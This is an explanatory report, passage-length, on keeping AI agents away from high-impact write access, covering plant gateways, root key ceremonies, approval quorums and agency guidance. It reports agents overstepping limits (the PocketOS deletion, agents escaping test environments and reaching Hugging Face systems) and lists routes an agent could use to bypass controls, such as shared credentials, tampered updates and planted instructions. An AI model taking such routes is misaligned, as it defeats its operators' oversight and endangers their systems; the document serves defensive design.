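4. It concludes that a bearing will probably fail within 30 days. It files a work order to replace the bearing and to reduce the flow from 50 to 40 litres a second until then.
5. An operator compares the advice with the plant's own instruments and changes the setpoint, the target value that the controller tries to maintain.

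The agent can write only to the maintenance system. Even if it had the controller's password, or hostile text had taken it over, it could not send the controller a command through the gateway. The operator's decision resembles an approval gate, except that the agent cannot carry out the change even after the operator agrees.

### How the agent could still affect the pump

The gateway blocks the agent's commands, but the agent can still give bad advice. If it misreads the data, or if somebody has planted an instruction in an old maintenance note, it might recommend a flow that overheats the motor. The controller should therefore reject setpoints outside a safe range, and the agent must not be able to change that range. CISA also suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, a mechanic with a handheld vibration meter could confirm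 a worn bearing in minutes.

Frequent false alarms would make such checks less likely. Suppose the waterworks has 200 pumps, two of which will fail next month. The agent flags both, but also flags 5% of the 198 healthy ones, which is about ten. Only

$$\frac{2}{2 + 10} \approx 17\%$$

of its work orders concern a failing pump, and staff may start to ignore them. The opposite error is harder to catch. If the agent overlooks a failing pump, it files no work order, and there is nothing for an operator to review. The waterworks should keep its regular inspections at least until it knows how often the agent misses a failure.

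Shared credentials can let an agent bypass a plant's one-way gateway if the plant also allows remote access. Many plants let equipment suppliers connect remotely for repairs, over a link that has to carry traffic both ways. If an engineer uses the same password for office systems and remote access, an agent that finds it can try to log in over that link. Separate accounts for the plant prevent this, as does a second login factor that the agent cannot supply. NIST describes a design with one authentication server for the office and another for OT. With a single shared server, an agent that controlled the office directory could create an operator's account for itself. The NCSC recommends opening remote connections only when needed, which would leave the agent little time to use a stolen password.

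A gateway that only sends data out cannot carry software updates into the plant, so they usually arrive through an update server in the DMZ or on an engineer's laptop. If the agent can alter files on that server, or can merge code into the controller's software, its changes will reach the pump when an engineer installs the next update. A separate team should test each update on equipment that is not in use and verify its digital signature, although a signature does not help if the agent altered the code before somebody signed it. Some controllers also have a physical key switch, which NIST advises leaving in the "Run" position except during programming. This typically prevents anyone from replacing the program over the network, but may not prevent them from changing a setpoint.

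A few less obvious paths remain:

- *Automatic integrations.* To save time, somebody might connect the maintenance system to the plant's scheduling software, so that a work order slows the pump without an operator. The agent could then control the pump by filing work orders.
- *Dependence on office systems.* If the plant stops whenever the billing system fails, an agent that damages the billing system also stops the pump.
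- *Gateway settings.* An agent that can edit a firewall's rules can open a route for itself. It cannot reverse a one-way gateway, but a technician can undo the protection by plugging in an ordinary cable beside it.
- *Leaked plans.* A one-way gateway does not keep exported data secret. If the plant also exports network diagrams, the agent could pass them to an attacker, who could use them to plan an attack on the pump.

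Most of these paths run through a person or another system, so $W(a)$ does not include the pump. But the pump may still be in the wider set $R(a)$, which contains everything the agent can reach by any chain of control. The waterworks therefore has to search for such chains, much as a company searches Active Directory for paths to Tier 0.

### Office and cloud networks

A company can apply the same pattern outside a plant. The administrative interfaces of its servers, switches, hypervisors and backup systems belong on a separate management network that ordinary office machines cannot reach. Agents get their own segment, with no route to the management network. Administrators should connect to that network from privileged access workstations, which the NCSC also recommends for plants.

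NIST points out that segmentation at a zone's border does not control traffic within the zone. An agent that edits code should therefore not share a segment with one that handles payroll. The strictest version, which the NCSC calls micro-segmentation, lets each machine contact only the few others it needs.

The gateway should refuse all outbound traffic from the agents' segment by default. A coding agent's allow-list might contain the model provider, the code repository and a store of approved software packages. With this list, the PocketOS agent could not have contacted Railway's API or used the token it found there. But if the agent had needed that API for its work on staging, the company would have had to allow it, and the deletion would have gone through because Railway's staging and production environments share an API.

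In the cloud, an allow-list of network addresses can permit or block access to a provider's interface, but it cannot let an agent read a volume while preventing it from deleting one. A gateway that inspects each request can distinguish reads from writes, but it must first decrypt the traffic, and the NCSC warns that an attacker who takes over such a device can read or alter everything that passes through it. Permitted destinations can also act on the agent's behalf, as when a code repository triggers a deployment pipeline.

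Logs need protection too, because investigators depend on them after an accident. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six agencies including ASD's ACSC, recommends isolating agents in network segments with no write access to logs. The gateway and the services an agent calls should record its actions and send the records to a separate log server. The agent can still influence their contents, for example by putting text into a request, so a second agent that reads the logs should treat them as untrusted.

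Segmentation also makes it easier to shut an agent out. The NCSC asks operators to prepare and test a plan for isolating a site. A waterworks with a one-way gateway could cut every other connection to its offices and still send out readings while the pumps keep running.

### Testing and a second layer

Official guidance supports segmentation mostly with engineering judgement. None of the documents from CISA, NIST or the NCSC compares accidents at segmented and unsegmented sites, or measures how often segmentation stops an AI agent. Several companies that contributed to CISA's guidance on AI, including Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, sell network security products. The basic argument is still strong, because a command cannot reach a system without a path to it. A company needs to know whether its network has paths that its diagrams don't show.

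CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched the network of one American critical infrastructure organisation for intruders. They found none, but they did find insufficient segmentation between office and OT systems, and local administrator credentials shared across many workstations. According to findings quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence communications, the control system had its own virtual network, but ordinary user accounts could reach it directly from office machines. One inspection does not show how common these weaknesses are. In 2026, agents being tested or trained at AI companies reached systems outside the environments meant to contain them.

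Somebody other than the network's designers should test the segmentation from the agent's own machine, with the agent's own credentials. The tester should try to reach every forbidden zone, including through permitted services, and repeat the test whenever the network or the agent's tools change. Testing in a plant needs care because it can disrupt equipment. NIST suggests simulations as one way to reduce that risk.

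The second layer should still work if the network barrier fails. Under the approach in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a system does not trust a request just because it came from inside the network. WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026), a summary for water utilities, describes this as continuously checking access against identity, context and risk. Office servers can usually run these checks, but many controllers cannot, and NIST recommends applying the approach mainly at Level 3 and above. The pump needs a different second layer, such as a hard-wired cut-out that stops the motor when it overheats, whatever commands the controller has received.

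## Root keys and certificate authorities under human control

The most thorough form of segmentation is to keep a machine off every network. IANA does this with the signing key at the top of the internet's domain name system, which it keeps in devices that are stored in safes, switched off. Several people have to meet in one room to use the key. Companies that issue website certificates follow a related rule that a person must order every signature by a root key.

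### From a root key to a website

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs proof that the server belongs to the bank. The server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a name such as `bank.example` to a public key. Each public key has a matching private key, which its owner keeps secret. Only someone with the private key can make a signature that anyone can check with the public key.

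The browser then works through a chain:

1. The browser already has a list of root certificates, chosen by its maker. Each one contains the public key of a root certificate authority (CA).
2. With a root's public key, the browser checks the signature on the certificate of an intermediate CA.
3. With the intermediate's public key, it checks the signature on the server's certificate.
4. The server proves that it has the private key that matches its certificate.

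A root certificate is a root of trust because no higher authority certifies it. Anyone who can use its private key can create an intermediate CA and certify their own server as a bank's, or as anyone else's. If they can also divert the bank's traffic, customers' browsers will probably accept the false server. Someone who steals a single server's private key can impersonate only the hosts named in that server's certificate.

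Many companies run a private certificate authority for their own machines. An agent that could use the authority's root key could issue itself a certificate identifying it as the payroll database or, where employees sign in with certificates, as any employee.

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, has a similar chain. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures, which software checks by following the chain up to a "trust anchor". RFC Editor's *RFC 9718*, the technical standard for publishing these anchors, notes that the reason for trusting an anchor comes from outside the protocol. For most of the internet, the anchor is IANA's root key.

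The two chains now depend on each other. Before a public CA issues a certificate, it uses DNS to check that the applicant controls the domain name. Since 15 March 2026, the *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, have required CAs to verify DNSSEC signatures back to IANA's root during these checks. Someone who misused the DNS root key and tampered with a CA's lookups might therefore also get a false website certificate.

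### A ceremony for the DNS root key

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2025), its practice statement for the root key, requires at least seven trusted people in four roles before anyone can sign. A ceremony goes roughly as follows:

1. *Request.* A month or two beforehand, Verisign, the company that maintains the top-level DNS records, sends IANA a file of public keys to be signed for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes.
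2. *Room.* A Ceremony Administrator and an Internal Witness open the safe room together.
3. *Safes.* Two Safe Security Controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the hardware security module and the material that activates it. The module is a device that signs with a key without revealing it.
4. *Quorum.* Three of seven Crypto Officers use their physical keys to take the activation material out of safe deposit boxes. They are representatives of the wider internet community.
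5. *Signing.* The participants compare hashes of the request, which are short values that change if anybody alters the file. The module then signs the keys.
6. *Record.* Three cameras film the room. IANA publishes the footage, the annotated script, the logs and the operating system of the signing computer.

The DNS root key signs only other keys, and a separate key signs the DNS records. Each ceremony produces signatures for a whole quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days, so people need to meet only four times a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) lists the last meeting of 2026, which is scheduled to run for four and a half hours on 12 November in Culpeper, Virginia.

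According to an audit report that IANA published, the equipment is off between ceremonies and only physical barriers protect it. An agent has no login to try and no network connection to send a command over.

An agent could still get the wrong key signed by changing the request before Verisign calculated the hash. The hashes would match, so the participants would sign the key even if they followed every step of the procedure. The systems that prepare the request therefore need protection too.

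### The rule for public certificate authorities

The CA/Browser Forum requires an authorised individual to "deliberately issue a direct command" each time a root CA signs. To create a root key, the CA must follow a written script while a qualified auditor watches or a video camera records. No single person may control the process or know the whole secret. Backing up or recovering the key requires at least two people.

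These rules are older than AI agents. The Forum adopted its first requirements in 2011, and the DNS root has been signed since 2010, according to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). The rules show that human control of root keys is workable, but they weren't based on a comparison of people with agents. An administrator who told an agent to run the ceremony would probably not be issuing a direct command, though the wording is ambiguous.

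The Forum's requirements also exempt private CAs that companies run internally, so a company that wants the same protection for its own root key has to adopt the rule itself.

### Automation at the leaves

At the other end of the chain from the root keys, fixed programs rather than AI agents do nearly all the work. Using a protocol called ACME, a web server requests a certificate, proves that it controls its domain name and installs the certificate without human help.

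The CA/Browser Forum is shortening the maximum lifetime of server certificates. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A company with 1,000 certificates that renewed each one on its last day would make about 1,800 renewals a year under the 200-day limit and about 7,800, or 21 a day, under the 47-day limit. Few companies would want to make that many renewals by hand.

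| Layer | What its private key can do | Who orders a signature | If somebody steals the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root CA | Certify intermediates | A person | Browser makers must remove the root from their products |
| Intermediate CA | Certify servers | Usually software | The CA above must revoke its certificate within seven days |
| Server | Prove the names in its certificate | Not applicable | The CA must revoke most certificates within 24 hours |

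Automation suits the bottom layer because a faulty certificate there affects few names, expires soon and is easy to revoke, whereas new root certificates last between about 8 and 25 years. Automating renewals also saves thousands of small tasks, while automating IANA's key ceremonies would save four afternoons a year.

There is a little evidence that automation has made the bottom layer more reliable. A speaker at ICANN's *DNSSEC & Security Workshop* (2026) said certificate errors were more frequent before ACME, but presented this as an impression rather than a measurement.

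Companies can let agents request certificates if they limit the names those certificates can cover. The CA/Browser Forum's rules describe intermediate CAs whose own certificates list the domains they may certify. A private CA can use the same technique to prevent an intermediate serving the test environment from certifying a production server. Letting an agent edit the company's public DNS records is riskier than it may appear, because public CAs often accept control of those records as proof of control over the name, so the agent could use that access to obtain certificates.

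### Secret sharing and the three-of-five quorum

A company can divide a root secret among several people with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require three of five holders, a program hides the secret $s$ in a random curve:

$$f(x) = s + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 \pmod p$$

Here $p$ is a prime number larger than the secret, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are random. The five holders receive the values $f(1)$ to $f(5)$. Any three of these values determine the curve and therefore the secret, $f(0) = s$. Any two fit every possible secret equally well, so two holders who combine their values learn nothing about it.

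For example, take $p = 17$, $s = 5$, $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 2$. The first three holders get 10, 2 and 15. To recover $s$, they calculate $3 \times 10 - 3 \times 2 + 15 = 39$, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. Real systems use very large primes. The machine that combines the shares holds the whole secret, so it should be offline as well.

Suppose that an attacker has compromised each holder with probability $q = 0.05$, independently of the others. The quorum fails if at least three are compromised:

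$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} q^i (1-q)^{5-i} \approx 0.0012$$

Requiring any three of five fairly trustworthy key holders to act together is about 40 times safer than relying on one of them alone. The quorum also tolerates absences. If each holder is reachable with probability 0.9, at least three are reachable with probability 0.991.

IANA makes a similar calculation. It claims that the chance of finding a group able to collude is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. This is plausible for an ordinary signing. The chance of at least three dishonest Crypto Officers among seven is 0.0038, and the chance of a dishonest controller in each of the two pairs is $0.0975^2$. With one administrator and one witness on duty, the result is

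$$0.0038 \times 0.0975^2 \times 0.05^2 \approx 9 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 11 million.

### Why five copies of a model are not five approvers

Both results assume that the approvers fail independently. If the five approvers are copies of one model, and a text that deceives one copy deceives them all, the quorum fails with probability 0.05, the same as a single copy.

Copies may not fail together every time, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Let $\beta$ be the share of cases in which all five approvers fail or hold together, with independence in the rest:

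$$P_{\text{fail}} = 0.05\,\beta + 0.0012\,(1-\beta)$$

Even if $\beta$ is only 0.1, the quorum fails with probability 0.006, five times what it would be if the approvers failed independently. The true $\beta$ for copies of a model is unknown, but it is probably high because the copies share the same training and would usually read the same request. Approvers built on different companies' models should do better, but they would not be fully independent. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, human testers and an AI classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

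Key holders can also fail at the same time for the same reason. Colleagues may get the same convincing email or defer to the same manager. Covid kept the root key's custodians from meeting, and slides from the network operators' group NOG.FI show that face-to-face ceremonies resumed only in 2022. Choosing holders from different organisations and countries makes such shared failures less likely.

### When the quorum cannot meet

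A system that needs several people also needs a plan for when some are absent. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) first calls for rescheduling the signing event. If the existing signatures would expire before the new date, staff film the event, sign statements about it and drill open the safe deposit boxes. If they cannot reach either of IANA's two facilities, they create a temporary key elsewhere and publish it as a new trust anchor. When they expect a long interruption, as in a pandemic, they can sign for extra quarters in advance.

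IANA's staff could still act without the Crypto Officers, but the three-of-seven rule makes doing so slow, physical and hard to hide.

The corporate equivalent is the emergency account, an administrator account that a company keeps in case normal sign-in fails, for example because the authentication service breaks or a mistaken rule locks everyone out. The account is usually exempt from some access rules, because the same fault could otherwise block it too. This exemption makes it very attractive to an attacker, and an agent that found its password could avoid many of the limits described so far.

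The company should keep the credential offline, for example as a hardware key in a safe that two people must open together. Every sign-in should set off an alarm, and administrators should practise using the account so that they discover problems such as an expired password before an emergency. Agents can watch for the alarm but have no reason to hold the credential.

### Candidates for permanent human control

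Root keys and emergency accounts are two of six areas where a company might keep write access in human hands.

| Area | What an agent with write access could do | Useful work that needs no such access |
|---|---|---|
| Identity administration | Give itself or another account more power | Find unused permissions and draft changes |
| Root secrets | Create identities that every machine trusts | Track expiry dates |
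| Emergency accounts | Sign in where other rules would refuse it | Report any use |
| Backup deletion | Make a recoverable loss permanent | Start backups and test restoring them elsewhere |
| Audit logs | Remove the record of its actions | Search and summarise a copy |
| The agents' policy store | Remove its own limits | Propose rules for people to review |

Calling such an area *human-controlled until shown safe* means that agents stay out only until they have a good enough record. *Human-controlled permanently* is a stronger claim, that no record would be good enough because the reason for excluding agents doesn't depend on how often they err. People commonly give four reasons for excluding agents, and not all of them support the stronger claim.

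After an agent has gone wrong, the company must rebuild from something the agent could not have altered, such as an offline backup or an emergency account. A long record of good behaviour doesn't remove this need, because the record may be misleading. This is a reason to bar agents permanently from one reliable means of recovery, but not to put every backup under human control. Isolating that means of recovery matters more than putting a person in charge of it, since a careless administrator can ruin a backup too. A vault that blocks all deletions for 30 days, whoever requests them, may protect a backup better than a human gatekeeper.

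**No agent should be able to grant itself privileges.** Here too, the agent's reliability does not matter, because a limit it can lift does not constrain it. Suppose we draw an arrow from each principal to every principal whose limits it can change. If no principal can change its own limits, directly or through a chain of others, the arrows never form a loop. With a finite number of principals, at least one must then have limits that no other principal can change. That principal could in theory be an agent. The rule permanently bars an agent from controlling its own policy store, but putting a person at the top needs a separate justification.

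Copies of a model fail together in present systems, which supports excluding AI agents from the quorum only until somebody shows otherwise. If all the copies fail together, one copy must be as reliable as the whole human quorum, with a failure rate of at most 0.0012. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about $3/0.0012 = 2{,}500$ independent trials without a failure. At four ceremonies a year, that would take more than 600 years, so the evidence would have to come from simulations, and attackers may find methods that the simulations left out.

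**Somebody must be accountable.** IANA checks the backgrounds of people in trusted roles at least every five years and can dismiss those who break the rules. Neither measure makes much sense for a model. Yet a CA is already responsible for millions of certificates that its software issues automatically, so accountability requires a named person to decide what the system may do, but that person need not perform every step. This argument for human responsibility applies for as long as law and custom hold people responsible. It also explains why a person, not an agent, should set the highest limits.

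### Human error, deception and speed

One argument against human control is that people make mistakes during key ceremonies. On 29 April 2024, an operator at the certificate authority IdenTrust was trying to create an intermediate CA. According to *IdenTrust*, a public incident thread on Mozilla's bug tracker, the operator typed a wrong parameter, and a root key that browsers trusted signed a malformed root certificate instead. A witness was present but noticed the error only afterwards. Five minutes later, the two began a second ceremony with the right parameter. The resulting certificate also broke the CA/Browser Forum's rules, because it contained a forbidden field that an automated check had missed two weeks earlier.

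IdenTrust revoked both certificates and reported no harm to outsiders from the malformed root. It then replaced the program with two separate ones, so that nobody could choose the wrong kind of certificate during a ceremony. One commenter wanted the production ceremony to automatically run the exact commands that had passed in testing, which would still leave a person to order the signature. The incident is a good argument for giving people fewer ways to make a mistake, but it does not show that an agent would have chosen the right parameter.

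Ceremonies may depart from the script fairly often. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a Crypto Officer called one ceremony the first without exceptions in their two years in the role. An exception isn't necessarily dangerous, and the script exists partly so that participants notice and record exceptions.

Deception is probably a bigger problem than typing errors. The professional testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of plainly dangerous commands. People at a key ceremony have more time and a script to compare with what they see, but they still rely on a screen. If all members of a quorum rely on the same screen, their approvals are less independent than their number suggests.

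Ceremonies are also slow. IANA aims to publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours of an emergency, whereas an automated attacker can do great damage in minutes. The planned replacement of the root key has taken years. NOG.FI's slides show that the pandemic disrupted preparations in 2021, that IANA abandoned a key made in 2023 because its hardware was nearing the end of its life, and that the next key was due to enter use in October 2026.

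A company can meet much of this objection by treating the power to withdraw access differently from the power to grant it. An agent that may suspend an account can respond to an attack at once, and people can restore the account later. But an agent that revoked every certificate would take every service offline, so the company must limit how many accounts an agent can suspend and how many certificates it can revoke. The agent must not be able to suspend the emergency accounts. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to plan for mass revocation and identify which steps software can carry out and which need a person.

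BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes* makes the broadest objection. It argues that an automated change can be well governed if its separation, evidence and stop conditions are equivalent to the ceremony's, and that the ceremony's form matters less than the accountability it provides. This is largely right, and the history of server certificates supports it. Automation took over their issuance once programs could check an applicant's control of a name and the damage from a mistake was small. But equivalence is hard to achieve, because five copies of a model are not as separate as five people, and logs that an agent can edit cannot serve as evidence of what it did.

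### Which areas could open to agents

However reliable agents become, no agent should ever control the policy store that sets its own limits, and at least one route to recovery should stay out of every agent's reach. That route should include an emergency account, the root secrets needed to rebuild trust, and a recent backup. People should hold the account and secrets, and a fixed retention period can protect the backup even from them.

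Audit logs are a slightly different case because nobody, human or agent, should be able to edit the record of their own actions. Software can delete old entries on a fixed schedule, and an agent could safely manage storage for logs about other systems, as long as a separate copy remained.

Much identity administration belongs in the "until shown safe" group. Creating an account for a new employee from a personnel record is routine, limited and easy to reverse. A company could let an agent do this after a trial, while people kept control of administrators' accounts and the groups that give access to Tier 0. The same applies to ordinary secrets, such as a test database's password, which software can replace automatically without touching the root secret above it.

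Before letting an agent make changes in a new area, people need independent logs of its past actions, tests that include attempts to deceive it, and a way to withdraw the permission. Each decision should cover one kind of action, because creating a thousand accounts correctly is little evidence of how the agent would handle a request to delete one.

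## Government guidance on agent privileges, and how far it is followed

The most detailed official advice for companies deciding what their agents may change is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote it with two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

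The guidance has no legal force, so an organisation may ignore it unless a law, regulator or contract separately requires the same measures. In a disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it.

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- *Privilege*: an agent has more access than its task needs, or somebody steals its identity.
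- *Design and configuration*: the system is badly set up, for example because it checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on outdated answers.
- *Behaviour*: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. One told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- *Structural*: errors spread between connected agents and tools.
- *Accountability*: nobody can work out afterwards which agent or decision caused the outcome.

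One incident can belong to several categories. The PocketOS incident falls under privilege because the agent had an overly broad token, and under behaviour because it used that token to delete something nobody had asked it to delete.

### Provisions on write access

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices and does not rank them. Four matter most for write access, and they appear in three different lists:

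| Provision | List | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may not modify their own privileges | Third-party components | Developers and vendors |
| Agents have no write access to logs | Isolation | Vendors and operators |
| A person approves high-impact actions beforehand | Human in the loop | Vendors and operators |
| Designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary | Human in the loop | Vendors and operators |

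A company that runs agents but does not build them could easily miss the first provision. Its wording is also slightly unclear. The same sentence bars agents from unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what, and some readers might think those exceptions also cover self-modification. The safer reading is that an agent may never change its own privileges. Companies should also prevent two agents from getting around this rule by widening each other's permissions.

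The agencies' examples of actions that need approval include system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. An agent that mistakes production for staging will treat a deletion as harmless, which is a good reason not to let agents decide which actions need approval.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the agents are copies of one model, their approvals are not independent checks.

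### The over-privileged procurement agent

In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers:

1. To save effort, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews this access only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses.
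4. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments.
5. The audit log shows a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection.

The agencies identify this as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Requiring human approval would stop the attack at step 4 if the organisation treats approving a payment as a high-impact action and the payment system enforces the requirement. Least privilege would also stop it there by letting the agent draft payments and contract changes but not approve them. In either case, a person could still accept a convincing false invoice.

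Some other provisions of the guidance would not help here. The agencies want agents to give fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call, but the real agent makes the calls in step 4 and can supply that proof. They also want a central service to check permissions at each request. If the agent's permissions are too broad, the payment will pass every check.

### The patching agent and the firewall logs

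In the second scenario, an agent installs security patches on a company's devices and has broad write access to their file systems. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

Three provisions of differing strength could prevent this. If the agent has no write access to logs, the deletion fails no matter who asks. If the system holds every request to delete logs until a person approves it, the deletion fails only if the reviewer notices the problem and refuses. Checking the requester against a list of user groups would stop this insider, but not one who belonged to the IT group.

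The first provision is the strongest but is hard to apply to a patching agent. Patching software usually needs high privileges on each machine, which let it delete any log stored there, directly or through a script in the patch. If the logs were also sent to a separate server on which the agent has no account, investigators would still have the record even if the agent deleted the local copy.

### Whether agents may do anything risky

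The agencies' strictest instruction is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out most work on production systems. But the agencies also recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and a gradual increase in agents' autonomy, neither of which would be much use to an organisation that never went beyond low-risk tasks.

The advice is consistent if the strict sentence describes where to start. In their conclusion, the agencies recommend beginning with low-risk tasks and urge caution while security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still maturing. They also ask for mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones autonomously, which leaves people free to approve it for those tasks. Some privileged calls are low-risk, such as restarting a server in a test environment.

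The guidance does not say when an organisation may move beyond low-risk tasks. It never defines a low-risk task, although it tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It recommends continuous evaluation as the basis for giving agents more access, but also warns that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. An organisation following both statements should expand agents' access slowly, starting with actions it can reverse.

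The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which the ACSC is part of, returned to the subject on 24 July, just after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test of their hacking ability. The models escaped partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software, and they gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ASD still called agents a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. It advised them to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and then expand the agents' autonomy, privileges and scope.

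The July advice omits the word "only" and states that privileges are expected to grow, which supports reading the May sentence as a starting point. ASD also refers readers to the May guidance and apparently sees no conflict between the two. But the May guidance is hard to apply to cyber defence, because hardly any defensive task is both low-risk and non-sensitive. An agent that investigates alerts reads confidential logs, and one that responds to them may disconnect machines or suspend accounts. A cautious first use would be to let an agent sort alerts from a copy of selected logs, with no power to act on them.

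ASD notes that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict its models, so the test did not reflect ordinary use. Even so, the test shows that a capable agent can gain access that nobody granted. Narrow permissions reduce the risk from such an agent, but a short list of permissions does not by itself make a task low-risk.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST is developing more detailed guidance, but most of it is unfinished. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use to protect their systems, and a control overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular situation. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplemental guidance, so an overlay for agents could turn "least privilege" into requirements that an auditor can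 check.

In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays for five uses of AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline for a different use, predictive AI. Both agent overlays were still proposals when NIST last updated the project's website, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, in October 2026. The new name comes from an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and does not mean that the overlays now cover more advanced systems.

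### NIST's work on agent identity

A second NIST project has moved faster. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The concept paper, an initial public draft from February 2026, consists mostly of questions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, these include whether an agent's identity should persist or be limited to one task, and how to issue and revoke its credentials.

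In August, two of the paper's authors drew on the public's replies in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about bad habits that agents are reviving. One is giving agents bearer tokens, which work for anybody who holds them, like the token that the PocketOS agent found in a file. The post recommends three newer standards that would limit what an agent can do with a token:

- *Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession* ties a token to a private key. The program signs each request with the key, and the server rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. A token found in a file is then useless on its own, but the protection fails if the agent can also use the key.
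- *Rich Authorization Requests* let a program ask for a specific permission, such as deleting one named volume, instead of a broad one such as managing all volumes.
- *Transaction Tokens*, still in development, carry information about the original authorisation from one agent or service to the next, to help ensure that permissions narrow as agents delegate work.

If $P_0$ is the first agent's set of permissions and $P_i$ is what the $i$-th agent in the chain receives, the aim is

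$$P_0 \supseteq P_1 \supseteq P_2 \supseteq \dots$$

Under this rule, no agent can pass on more privileges than it received. An agent can still pass on all of them, so somebody has to decide which ones each subtask needs.

NIST also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who get frequent requests become used to clicking "allow". A less familiar danger comes from a feature of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, that lets an agent ask its user for information in the middle of a task. If the agent asks for a password and the user supplies it, the agent can impersonate the user and bypass the limits on its own identity.

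On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity systems. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they treat each agent as a distinct identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet all ten. It plans to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example designs.

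### NIST's definition of a control incident

Earlier that month, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate agents. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that they can also apply to organisations that deploy agents. They include least privilege, strict lists of permitted network destinations and ways to stop an agent quickly. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations.

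The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker told the agent to do it. The deletion at PocketOS therefore seems to qualify, while the patching agent's deletion of the firewall logs does not. A company that counts only control incidents would miss every case of prompt injection. It should record those too, since the same excessive permission can cause either kind of loss.

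### OWASP and least agency

The OWASP foundation's 2026 list of risks for agentic applications introduces the idea of least agency, which Aikido, a security company, summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits which actions an agent can take, while least agency also limits how far it can act on its own. For example, two agents may both have permission to restart a server, but one has less agency because it has to ask an engineer each time, while the other can act alone at night.

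The idea is useful because many agents, such as Azure SRE Agent, have an autonomy setting separate from their permissions. But, as with any approval gate, lowering autonomy gives little protection if the agent already holds a credential it can use without approval.

One entry on the list, ASI03, covers the abuse of identities and privileges. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes several patterns of abuse. In one, a powerful agent passes all its access to a helper that needs only a little. Narrowing permissions at each delegation would prevent this. In another, an agent stores credentials in its memory and they are misused in a later session. A company that deletes an agent's account at the end of a task may overlook this risk, because the stored credentials can belong to somebody else.

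### What is final and what is binding

None of these documents binds a private company by itself:

| Document | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance, May 2026 | Final | Advice |
| Australian advice, July 2026 | Final | Advice |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed | None |
| NIST concept paper on agent identity, February 2026 | Initial draft | None |
| NIST's ten principles, October 2026 | Blog post, with a practice guide to follow | None |
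| Incident practices, October 2026 | Published | Voluntary |
| OWASP list for 2026 | Published | Industry advice |

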